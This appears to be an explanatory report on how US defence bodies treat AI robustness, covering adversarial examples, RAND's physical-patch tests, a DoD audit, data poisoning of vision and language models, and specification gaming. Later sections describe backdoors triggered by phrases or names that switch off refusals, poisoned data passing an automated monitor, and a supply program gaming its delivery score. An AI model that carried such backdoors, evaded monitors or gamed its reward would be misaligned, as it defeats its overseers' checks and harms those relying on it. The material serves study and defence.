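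Just above this passage, the department was more exact. It wrote that Directive 3000.09, the 2012 rule on autonomous weapons, requires weapons to work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". From that phrase, a tester could plan one exercise for the environment and another for the adversary. The paragraph on robust AI names two kinds of attack but no natural conditions.

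Specialists soon gave the phrase a narrower meaning. In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence*, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) described the plans of a working group on attacks against AI, with members from defense and intelligence organisations. They quoted the department's four adjectives as evidence that it wanted "Trustworthy AI", and borrowed six qualities of trustworthy AI from the consulting firm Deloitte. Two of these, "Robust/Reliable" and "Safe/Secure", each joined two properties as if they were one. The group's project on robustness concerned the overlap between trustworthy AI and adversarial robustness, so it was unlikely to give much attention to failures caused by natural conditions such as snow.

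### A classifier with 1,000 inputs

A linear classifier shows why resistance to natural change and resistance to attack are different things. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The example here follows an argument in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the model takes 1,000 numbers from a photograph, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the model answers "vehicle" when the total is above zero:

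score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

A photograph of a truck scores 0.5. Now let every input move by 0.01, up or down.

An attacker who knows the weights picks the direction of each move. Inputs with a positive weight go down and inputs with a negative weight go up, so that every move lowers the score by 0.001. Together they lower it by

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

The score drops from 0.5 to −0.5, and the model no longer reports a vehicle.

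Random noise moves each input by the same amount, but in a direction that chance decides. Most of the moves cancel out. The standard deviation of the total, a measure of its typical size, is

√1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

The score usually stays between about 0.47 and 0.53. Noise would have to shift it by almost 16 standard deviations to make the model miss the truck, which in practice never happens. A tester could try a million noisy copies of the photograph without seeing a failure, and an attacker making changes of the same size would still succeed on the first attempt.

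This gap widens as the number of inputs grows, because the attacker's shift grows in proportion to that number and the noise only with its square root. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the square-root relation for linear classifiers and extended it to other models, including neural networks, provided the boundary between one answer and another curves only slightly. They also found that an attacker who can use only a random 1 percent of the possible directions of change needs a change about ten times as large as an attacker with full control. In a big image, that change may still be too faint to notice.

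Training on random noise does little to protect a network from attack either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked networks that read handwritten digits. An ordinary network got 89.4 percent of the attacked images wrong. Networks trained on images with one of two kinds of random noise got 86.2 and 90.4 percent wrong. Training on attacked images reduced the error rate to 17.9 percent.

Noise tests can still be informative if testers raise the noise until the model breaks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, pointed out that for a linear model the error rate in noise determines exactly how far away the nearest error is:

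d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. In the truck example, noise with a strength of about 0.068 on each input would make the model fail 1 percent of the time. The tester could calculate from this that an attacker needs to move each input by only 0.005. Ford and colleagues found that the same relation approximately held for several neural networks. Testers can therefore learn much more about a model's resistance to attack by finding the noise level at which it begins to fail than by checking that it passes at one low level.

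Snow brightens large parts of a picture at once, so its effects, unlike those of random noise, need not cancel. Suppose 600 of the weights are negative and 400 positive, and snow raises every input by 0.01. The score falls by 0.2, far more than with random noise but far less than with an attack. Real snow changes pixels by much more than 0.01, so it can make the model fail even if nobody has looked for its weak points.

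### Average case and worst case

Researchers express the two kinds of robustness as two different targets. For natural change, the target is a low average loss under the conditions of use:

average over (x, y) from Q of ℓ( f_θ(x), y )

Here ℓ is the loss, as before, and Q stands for the photographs the model will meet in service, say in January, which differ from the summer collection P on which it trained. For attacks, the target is a low loss after the most harmful change within some limit:

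average over (x, y) from P of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The change is δ and the limit on its size is ε. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions using Mixture of Class Specific Experts* (2023) describes adversarial training, the standard defence for the second target, as two alternating steps. A program searches for the change to each example that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that error.

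To use the first formula, the owner has to decide which conditions belong in Q, and these can differ as much as a winter in Norway and a summer in Iraq. To use the second, the owner has to choose ε and the kind of change an attacker can make. The department's paragraph doesn't specify any of these.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) specified, for research purposes, what an image classifier should be robust against. They took a standard collection of photographs and applied 15 kinds of damage, including snow, frost, fog and blur, each at five strengths. They asked researchers not to train on the damaged pictures, because they wanted to see how models coped with something new. The error rate on clean pictures fell from 43.5 percent for the older classifier AlexNet to 23.9 percent for the newer ResNet-50. But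 the newer classifiers were not noticeably more robust, because relative to their accuracy on clean pictures, they lost about as much under corruption as AlexNet did.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried a defence against attacks, one that other researchers had already defeated, and found that it made the model's answers much steadier under ordinary small changes. A method can therefore fail to stop attacks and still improve the other kind of robustness.

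### How NIST sorted the terms

Researchers, like officials, used the word loosely, and they had not settled its meaning when the Pentagon borrowed it. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that much of the literature used "robustness" interchangeably with adversarial robustness, while speech researchers were more concerned with street noise and wind. Tocchetti and colleagues, after reviewing hundreds of papers, called the notion "ill-defined". In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) found a further meaning, tolerance of wrong labels in the training data, and judged that "robustness" corresponded closely to "reliability" in the Australian government's AI principles.

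NIST, the US standards institute, made a more careful attempt in the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had ordered it to write. In the chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), robustness comes under the heading "valid and reliable". It has the same meaning as "generalizability", the ability of a system to maintain its performance under a variety of circumstances. Adversarial examples and data poisoning come under another heading, "secure and resilient", together with the theft of models and training data. The aims in the DoD summary fit this scheme roughly as follows:

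| Aim in the DoD summary | Example with the vehicle finder | Closest heading in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | A driver relies on a map that omits snow-covered trucks | Safe; valid and reliable |
| Resilience to hacking | An intruder replaces the model | Secure and resilient |
| Resilience to spoofing | Someone paints a pattern on a truck roof | Secure and resilient |
| Less unexpected behavior | The model fails in an unfamiliar season | Valid and reliable |
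| Less bias | The training photographs cover only one region | Fair, with harmful bias managed; valid and reliable |

The separation is incomplete. NIST defines a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected changes in its environment, which would include snow. The "variety of circumstances" in its definition of robustness could include an attacker, and the chapter states that resilience "relates to robustness". Still, the framework lists adversarial examples among security concerns, next to references to NIST's cybersecurity guidance, while its demand for realistic test sets would cover winter conditions. Unlike the DoD summary, the framework also says that a robust system should limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment in each case. It is now revising the framework.

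### RAND's case that the danger was overstated

How much attention robustness against attacks deserved depended on how dangerous the attacks were. In 2019, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas that attacks on AI would affect most immediately. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, were less alarmed. Their 2022 study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implied.

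The study uses an imaginary operation in which "Blue", the American side, is looking for a valuable piece of enemy equipment that "Red" wants to keep hidden. Blue searches with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, and uses AI to sort through all three. Red may alter physical things, such as paint, reflectors or its own transmissions, but not Blue's digital files. To change those, Red would first have to get into Blue's network, where it could do worse damage by other means.

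Zhang and colleagues first tested how much Red needed to know about a model to attack it. They trained a small network to 73 percent accuracy on simple pictures and attacked it digitally. The attack reduced accuracy to 8 percent when Red had complete knowledge of the model, and to 18 percent when Red had neither the training data nor the right design. Secrecy helped Blue only a little in this experiment, although the study recommends protecting such information.

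Putting an attack into practice was much harder. On a computer, the patches cut detection almost to zero for all three models tested. The team then drove a Jeep with printed patches through high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. The patches worked at low altitude but failed above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that Red would need patches at least as big as football fields at the distances where military aircraft operate.

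In simulated radar images, foot-wide reflectors on top of vehicles lowered a combined score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors placed at random had no effect, and retraining brought the score back to 56 percent. A sophisticated attack on a system that identified speakers lowered its accuracy from 82 to 70 percent. Simpler changes to the recordings lowered it more, to 56 percent with added static and to 32 percent with a slightly lower sampling rate.

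These results make a good case against patches on moving vehicles seen from far away, but other parts of the argument are weaker. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even a patch with a 99 percent success rate would let Blue spot the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but successive frames look nearly the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The study also left out decoys, which make a system see things that are not there. The research ended in August 2021, when attacks on speech systems were improving quickly and the team thought these attacks might be approaching military relevance. Woo and Lee's 2026 test of an outdoor patch is another reason not to treat the study as final.

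Although natural robustness was not their subject, the experiments also showed ordinary conditions causing errors without an attack. One of the three models often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch on the vehicle. When the team sent voice clips over a real radio, static spoiled the automatic transcription of both the unaltered and the attacked clips.

Others have shared RAND's view that the setting matters more than the mathematics. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for managing the danger through the design of the whole system. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker can reach it. This supports the department's decision to make cybersecurity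 a precondition. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, takes a middle position, treating cyber defence as the first line against probably most adversarial attacks but still calling for testers to attack the AI component itself.

RAND's remedies included comparing several sensors, since a printed patch does not fool a radar. The researchers warned that this is easy to do badly, and cited a case with no attacker, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had three kinds of sensor, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement.

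### How far defences have come

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the most recent broad measurement for image classifiers. It collects results for 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024, and compares each with ordinary models on the same task. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, correctly classifies 93.6 percent of clean pictures and 75.28 percent of attacked ones. The 98 models in that test average 53.44 percent under attack. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 categories, the average under attack is 46.69 percent, even though the attacker may change each pixel only half as much.

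That is real progress from the 8 percent for RAND's undefended network, but even in the best case the attacker still succeeds on about one picture in four. These figures also assume a tight limit on the attacker, who may not change any pixel in a CIFAR-10 image by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Paint on a roof exceeds that limit, so the figures do not cover patches.

Making a model robust to attack also tends to make it less accurate on clean (unattacked) inputs. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 gets 99.5 percent of clean pictures right, about six points more than the most robust one. Where Bunzel could compare models of exactly the same design, adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points on average, depending on the test. Most papers on defences do not report this loss. The loss is not inevitable, since adversarial training made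 Goodfellow and colleagues' digit reader slightly more accurate on clean digits. Sanderson and colleagues explain that such gains tend to appear with small training sets and losses with large ones.

Language models have no direct equivalent of a figure like Bunzel's. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly tiny amount, and a person typing into a chatbot can write anything, so there is no obvious ε to put into the formula. Testers instead count how many of their own attacks succeed, and the result depends on how inventive they were. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the first edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks, published in January 2024, described existing defences as "incomplete at best".

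### Does a commander need to know the cause?

A defender of the strategy's wording could reply that a commander does not care why a model fails. A truck the model misses is just as dangerous whether snow or paint hid it. A strategy is written for commanders and budget officials, who need a system that keeps working, and a broad word is enough to express that need. A broad word also leaves fewer gaps, because if one office handles weather and another handles attackers, some failures will belong to neither.

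Ford and colleagues argued that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two signs of one underlying weakness, and found that adversarial training also made models more resistant to noise. They wanted researchers studying the two problems to work together, and to test defences against adversarial attack on corrupted images as well. Some remedies help with both problems, since a second sensor or an alert analyst may identify a truck correctly whether noise or an attack caused the model's error.

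Yet a commander has reason to care why a model failed. If snow caused the failure, the unit can stop relying on the model until spring. But an enemy who has found a pattern that fools the model can put it on every truck before the next flight. Zhang and colleagues made a related point about the radar contest of the Second World War, in which the advantage went to the side that first noticed that the enemy had defeated its equipment. A unit cannot react that quickly if its reports record only that the system "was not robust".

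The two kinds of robustness also compete for funding, and protecting a model against attack can make it less accurate in ordinary use. A commander who faces bad weather but no capable attacker would be worse off with a model that misses more vehicles every day in exchange for protection against an attack that never comes. A commander who does face a capable attacker might gladly accept that trade. Neither can choose if the supplier has promised only "robustness", and a supplier whose model passes a noise test could claim to have delivered it.

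"Robust" is therefore a reasonable word for what the department wants, but it is too broad to be a requirement. A few more words are enough to fix this, as the department's own researchers at DARPA showed when they called a programme "Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception". For the vehicle finder, a usable requirement might include two tests, because a supplier could pass one and fail the other. The model would have to find nine in ten vehicles with snow on the ground, and eight in ten when an enemy may cover one square metre of each roof with any pattern.

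## How did attacks on models come to be treated as data protection?

In February 2019 the Department of Defense promised to make its AI more resilient to hacking and "adversarial spoofing". Sixteen months later, its Inspector General published the *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). The auditors visited six AI projects and checked passwords, locks and virus scans, but did not test whether anyone could fool the models or plant images in the training data. When an Army official raised attacks on models in a comment on the draft, the auditors replied that a guide to classifying information should address the concern.

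### A narrower question

The auditors set out in April 2019 to look for gaps in the governance, protection and ownership rights of the department's AI data and technologies. They soon learned that the department had no common framework or standards for AI, and that each service and agency was running its own projects. They therefore narrowed the audit to how much progress the department had made on a framework and whether its components protected AI data and technologies "from internal and external cyber threats".

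Those last words left out many attacks on models. The audit's glossary defines a cyber attack as one that comes "via cyberspace" and aims to disrupt a computer system, destroy the integrity of data or steal information. This definition would cover an intruder who changed labels on a server, but not someone who painted a truck roof. It is unclear whether it would cover someone who put misleading pictures on a public website for engineers to download.

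The most likely reason for the choice is that auditors need a written rule to compare practice with. NIST had published two catalogues of security controls, one for federal computer systems and one for contractors, and the department required its components and contractors to follow them. The auditors noted that these rules applied to all information technology, not only AI. The auditors had no equivalent rules for adversarial examples, and NIST would not publish the first edition of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning for more than three years. The wording of the 2019 strategy seems to have had little influence, since the auditors' six-point summary of it mentions neither spoofing nor robustness.

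The auditors found that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department had created in June 2018 to coordinate its AI work, was behind schedule. The center had hired staff and started projects, but the department still lacked the standard definition of AI that Congress had required by August 2019. Five organisations gave the auditors five different definitions, and colleagues within one organisation disagreed. A technical manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory listed a missile project as AI, but the project's manager said that the missiles followed predefined flight formations and that the project was not AI.

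### Six projects out of 446

The department's existing list included 456 AI projects, but some had ended. After asking 23 components to check the list, the auditors counted 446. They sorted these into six groups, put each group in random order with a spreadsheet, and took the first suitable project from each. Six projects are too few to show how common a weakness was across the department, and the auditors described the sample as nonstatistical.

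Four of the projects belonged to the Army's Intelligence and Information Warfare Directorate, the Marine Corps Directorate of Analytics and Performance Optimization, the Naval Information Warfare Center and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Contractors ran the other two, one for the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) and one for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The auditors found weaknesses at all six sites.

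| Weakness | Military sites | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak passwords, or no second proof of identity at login | Marine Corps, Air Force | DTRA |
| Virus scans that skipped subfolders | None | SCO |
| No scans for software vulnerabilities | None | DTRA |
| No regular review of what users did | Army, Marine Corps | SCO |
| Computers that did not lock soon enough when idle | Air Force | SCO, DTRA |
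| Poor physical security | Army, Marine Corps, Navy | SCO, DTRA |

Some of the lapses were ordinary. Marine Corps staff needed an electronic card to enter their server room, but the auditors found the master key on a desk. The SCO contractor's administrator had set workstations to lock after 15 minutes, but the setting did not work and the administrator had not checked it. A Marine Corps analyst saw no threat, reasoning that the computers had no internet connection and the people on the project were trustworthy. The auditors answered that authorised people can also commit sabotage and espionage.

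The auditors made 34 recommendations, if each lettered part is counted separately. Seven were for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to establish a governance framework, including a definition of AI, an inventory of projects, a shared store of data and tools, and a security classification guide. Twenty were for the four services to correct their passwords, monitoring, automatic locks and physical security, and seven were for DTRA and SCO to make sure that contractors did the same. None involved attacking a model as a test or searching training data for planted examples.

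When the audit was published, the auditors had closed three recommendations and reached agreement on 23, leaving eight unresolved. The Navy and SCO disputed findings about physical security, and an Army general objected that the Army site had not been handling classified or sensitive data. The arguments were about which security rules applied to whom. Only one comment in the published exchanges, from the Army, questioned whether those rules were enough for AI.

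### Data that anyone can download

The Air Force laboratory's system administrator said that idle computers were not locked because the project used publicly available data, so there was nothing to protect. The Army project also used public data, and the Navy team said it had not yet started using the department's own data.

This is a good argument if the danger is theft, since nobody needs to steal what anyone can download. But making a collection public may make it easier to poison, because strangers may be able to add pictures to it, as in the case of the trucks with orange squares on their roofs. Instead of making this point, the auditors replied that the data might become sensitive as the project grew, which is also a concern about secrecy.

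The DoD Inspector General's auditors warned that someone who got into the Marine Corps server room could interfere with the servers, and that weak locks put the "confidentiality and integrity" of data at risk. But in its short public summary, the Inspector General described the consequence of weak controls as theft, saying that malicious actors could break in and steal information about valuable AI technologies. The department's own model still works after a theft, but a poisoned model may fail when the enemy chooses.

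### The Army's comment

In an optional comment on the draft, the director of the Army's AI task force wrote that AI systems are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, that nobody can predict their behaviour in every situation, and that attackers can exploit the resulting gaps. The director also warned that hackers might reverse-engineer a model to find its weaknesses or recover parts of its training data. The director wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to consult bodies such as NIST and develop protections for weaknesses that ordinary information technology does not have.

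The auditors agreed that the department needed overall guidance, and wrote that acting on their recommendation for a security classification guide "should address the Director's concerns". The guide would tell staff what information was sensitive or classified and how to mark it.

A classification guide would address some of these attacks, because an attacker who does not know how a model works has more trouble fooling it or working out what data it was trained on. The benefit can be small, however, as Zhang and colleagues at RAND later found when they attacked a network without its training data or the correct design. Classifying documents also does nothing about pictures from outside, because whoever made them already knows what is in them.

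The guide was a limited remedy, and the department's chief information officer wanted it to cover only data that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center produced or explicitly modified. The auditors insisted that Congress had asked for guidance on all of the department's AI activities. The recommendation was one of the eight that remained unresolved.

### Eleven attacks and six kinds of control

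Seven of the 11 attacks that Siva Kumar and colleagues had listed the year before break no technical rule of access. The table shows whether each attack breaks such a rule, according to the group, and gives an assessment of what the audited controls, such as strong passwords and vulnerability scans, could do against it.

| Attack | Breaks an access rule? | Would the audited controls help? |
|---|---|---|
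| Altering a digital input | No | Rarely |
| Altering a physical object | No | No |
| Poisoning training data | No | Only if the data sit on a protected system |
| Questioning a model to recover private features of its data | No | Reviews of user activity might reveal it |
| Questioning a model to learn whether a record was in its training data | No | The same |
| Questioning a model in order to copy it | No | The same |
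| Making a model do a task its owner never intended | No | The same |
| A model's supplier recovers the customer's training data | Yes | Hardly, because the supplier already has access |
| Tampering with a model that others download | Yes | Hardly, because it happens on another system |
| A model's supplier plants a backdoor | Yes | Hardly, for the same reason as with data recovery |
| Exploiting ordinary software flaws | Yes | Yes |

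Passwords protect less than they seem to against the four attacks that do break access rules. Siva Kumar and colleagues attributed these attacks to a trusted party who misuses access, and a password does not stop someone who already has access. They also noted that in one of the four, a supplier who recovers training data may be within its rights, depending on the contract.

The "no" for poisoning needs a qualification, because the access controls in the audit can make poisoning harder. If the training data come from a locked server, an outsider has to break in before planting anything. But one of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, where any user could talk to it, and people corrupted it that way. Whether access control stops poisoning therefore depends mostly on where the data come from, which the auditors treated only as a question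 of how sensitive the data were.

### Planted data and dirty data

Poisoning can also stop being treated as a separate problem when it is grouped with routine quality checks, a different kind of data protection. Suppose the engineers building the vehicle finder have 100,000 training images, and a hurried contractor has mislabeled 3 percent of them. A supervisor checks 500 images drawn at random and finds about 15 errors. The chance of finding none is less than one in four million, so a modest check is enough to show that the contractor's work needs redoing.

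Now suppose that the labels are sound except for 100 planted images. Each shows a truck with an orange square on its roof and carries the label "no vehicle". The probability that the supervisor's 500 images include none of them is the number of ways to draw 500 images from the 99,900 good ones, divided by the number of ways to draw 500 from the whole collection:

C(99,900, 500) / C(100,000, 500) ≈ 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

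The check misses every planted image about 61 percent of the time. The supervisor would need to look at about 3,000 images to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one planted image, and a single wrong label among that many would look like an ordinary mistake. If the attacker used the clean-label method in NIST's catalogue, the label would be correct.

Measuring accuracy does not help much either, because the model does as well as before on trucks without an orange square. If the engineers hold back a tenth of the collection for testing, ten of the planted images might be in it. But those ten are also labeled "no vehicle", so a model that has learned the trigger is scored as correct on them.

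For dirty data, the supervisor asks how many labels are wrong, and a sample gives a good estimate. For poisoning, even a tiny number of bad images can matter, so it is more useful to ask who supplied each image and whether anyone could have changed it since.

Official guidance now covers both attacks and failures that involve no attacker, but it treats both as data security. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security*, which covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, its term for gradual distribution shift. The paper still distinguishes drift from malicious changes and discusses them separately. But drift includes the vehicle finder's trouble with snow, which involves no security breach. A security office that defines its job by the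 paper's title will be responsible for such problems as well as for attacks, and access controls and digital signatures will not help it with problems caused by the weather.

### The case for protecting everything around the model

The auditors' approach has a serious defence. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, the 2023 survey that favours changing the whole system over changing the model, proposes a specific measure against poisoning. Each time someone labels an image, the system attaches a cryptographic signature to the image and label together. If anyone later alters either, the signature no longer matches. The attacker then has to act earlier, by supplying a doctored image before the labelling or by taking a job as a labeller. Having several people label each image makes the second route harder, and engineers who discover an attack can go back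 to an older, sound version of the data.

The survey also has a simple calculation of when a hardened model is worth having. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that hardening costs. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the hardened model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors are equally expensive. Hardening then pays only if

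z < A · p

If a model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of its inputs, a hardened version must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using. In Bunzel's comparison, adversarial training lowered accuracy by at least 4 points on average, far more than the 0.95 points this allows. With a 4-point loss, hardening breaks even only if a successful attack does about 4.4 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Attacks on a company's spam filter may never do that much harm, but attacks on a military unit's model easily could if the enemy chooses which trucks to hide.

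One of the survey's eight case studies directly supports the Inspector General. A facial recognition company had misconfigured a web service, so anyone could obtain its code and training data. Attackers could have used that material to design attacks with full knowledge of the system. The model needed hardening because of a lapse in basic security, the sort that the auditors were looking for. Another case involved antivirus software that customers run on their own computers. Because any customer could study the product, the survey concluded that hardening the model was one of the only workable options.

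The survey is less convincing on poisoning. It rates poisoning by an outsider as "unrealistic" and reports finding no real example of such an attack by someone with minimal access to the model. But it excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, and its examples of these include Tay, which Siva Kumar and colleagues counted as poisoning. Whether the attackers used an algorithm makes little difference to an organisation that has to repair a corrupted system. The low rating also rests partly on the idea that an attacker who must change a lot of data would do better to try something else, and later experiments have weakened that idea.

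### Borrowing the processes of cybersecurity

In July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and a programme at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center brought together security specialists, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials to discuss how far cybersecurity could cover attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reported that most participants wanted to extend existing cybersecurity processes to AI and saw no need for separate ones.

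They used "processes" to mean how organisations manage known weaknesses. Security specialists give each published software flaw an identifying number, score how dangerous it is, and agree with the manufacturer on when to disclose it. Organisations could do the same when somebody finds a pattern that hides trucks from a model that detects vehicles. This proposal is much easier to defend than relying on passwords and locks, because a process for recording and ranking flaws can work even when the attacker never touches the owner's computers.

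The participants also saw where the comparison with ordinary software fails:

- **Origin.** A flaw in a model usually comes from the interaction between its training data and the training method, so it is hard to predict before training ends.
- **Repair.** Engineers may have to retrain the model to fix a flaw, which can be expensive and can make it less accurate. Sometimes they cannot fix it at all.
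- **Lifetime.** Some organisations update their models constantly or adapt them for each device, so an attack or a remedy that works on one version may not work on the next.
- **Definition.** It is often unclear what counts as an attack. A person who wears sunglasses may confuse a face recognition system without meaning any harm.

Because of these differences, Musser and colleagues expected owners to keep using some models with known flaws and to limit the damage by other means. They warned organisations against making their existing security teams responsible for AI without extra training and resources. They also urged researchers who study attacks to learn from those who study algorithmic bias, because both problems can come from poor data and bad design choices. In this respect, an attack on a model may be more like a data-quality problem than a break-in.

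US anti-hacking law has the same mismatch. Much of the main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on whether someone accessed a computer without permission, which many attacks on models do not require. Another part of the act forbids damaging a computer without authorization and might cover some of these attacks. The participants advised against changing the law for now, because other laws probably already forbid malicious attacks and a new offence of "AI hacking" could easily be too broad.

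Musser and colleagues report a consensus of invited experts. They did not test whether the borrowed processes work, and individual contributors did not endorse every recommendation. Siva Kumar helped to organise the workshop, so its agreement with the 2019 list is not independent confirmation. Participants noted that most known attacks had taken place in research settings, and that organisations had few trusted ways to tell one another about real ones.

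### How much poison is enough?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 percent. That would make large models safer, because few attackers could supply even a small share of the text they learn from. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

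Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach a harmless backdoor, in which the model produces gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise behaves normally. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

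In smaller experiments with other backdoors, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned a later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the trigger switched off the refusals.

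This is much worse than the orange squares for a supervisor who checks random samples. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model learned from about 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were of similar length, there were about 155 million. A random check of 500 documents would miss every poisoned one more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the supervisor would have to read about 430,000 for an even chance of finding a poisoned one.

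The result also shows a limit of signatures. A signature shows that nobody has changed a document since it was signed, so if a developer collects a poisoned page from the web and signs it, the page will still pass the signature check. Knowing where a page came from is more useful, because the developer can then leave out sources that strangers can edit. But a developer who needs hundreds of billions of words cannot be very selective.

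The figures from Souly and colleagues undermine the argument that poisoning is unrealistic because it takes too much data. The study did not show that 250 documents would be enough for every purpose, since gibberish is simple to teach and the models tested were far smaller than the largest in use. The figures also do not carry over directly to a vehicle finder, which learns from labelled photographs.

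Screening every document automatically avoids the limits of sampling, but it can still miss harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a stress test at Anthropic, training data could pass an automated monitor and still teach a small research model harmful behaviour.

Adding good data is another remedy. It usually works for careless labels, but its effect on poisoned data is harder to predict. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. *Homeopathic Learning*, a study from November 2026, reports the opposite effect when clean and poisoned examples are mixed.

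In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote number sequences for a user called Michael. A student model trained on a few thousand of these sequences still answered in English, so the poisoning appeared to have failed. The researchers then added sequences that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the student answered in German when a prompt contained the name Michael and in English when it contained other names. Presumably the student learned when to answer in German from the contrast with the clean sequences.

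A quality inspector would have found nothing wrong with either set of numbers. Testing a student model trained only on the suspicious set would not have revealed the backdoor either, because it appeared only after the researchers added the clean data. A developer who wants to rule out this kind of poisoning therefore has to test the model trained on the final mixture, without knowing which name triggers the backdoor.

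## What happened to the failure of giving a system the wrong goal?

Access controls and signatures protect a model's data, but they cannot be used to check whether its makers gave it the right goal. The national research plans of 2016 and 2019 featured the failure of giving a system the wrong goal prominently, under the name "goal misspecification". In the May 2023 update, NSTC used the term "specification gaming" and listed it among the long-term risks, beside artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can). By then researchers had published dozens of examples, many from quite simple systems.

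### More deliveries, fewer supplies

Suppose an army uses a program to assign ten trucks to two camps each morning. Each truck carries five tonnes and can drive for eight hours a day. The round trip takes two hours to Camp A and eight hours to Camp B. Camp A uses 20 tonnes a day, or four loads, and Camp B uses 40 tonnes, or eight loads. The commander wants both camps supplied. The programmers need something to count, so they give the program one point for each completed delivery and let it improve its assignments by trial and error.

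A human dispatcher would send one truck to Camp A four times and eight trucks to Camp B once each, and keep one in reserve. That plan earns 12 points. Moving a truck from Camp B to Camp A loses one delivery and gains four, so each move raises the score by three. The program therefore sends all ten trucks, including the reserve, to Camp A.

| | Dispatcher's plan | Program's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks to Camp A, Camp B and reserve | 1, 8 and 1 | 10, 0 and 0 |
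| Score (completed deliveries) | 12 | 40 |
| Tonnes to Camp A, which needs 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Tonnes to Camp B, which needs 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Share of the two camps' total need met | 100% | 33% |

In symbols, let R be the reward the program receives for a plan and V the plan's value to the commander. Specification failure has occurred when the program replaces plan p with plan p′ and

R(p′) > R(p) but V(p′) < V(p)

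As with the vehicle finder that flags every tile, better data would not help. More training would not help either, because it would make the program better at earning points for the wrong behavior.

The programmers can improve the score by counting only the loads that a camp needs. If a and b are the numbers of loads delivered to the two camps, the new score is

min(a, 4) + min(b, 8)

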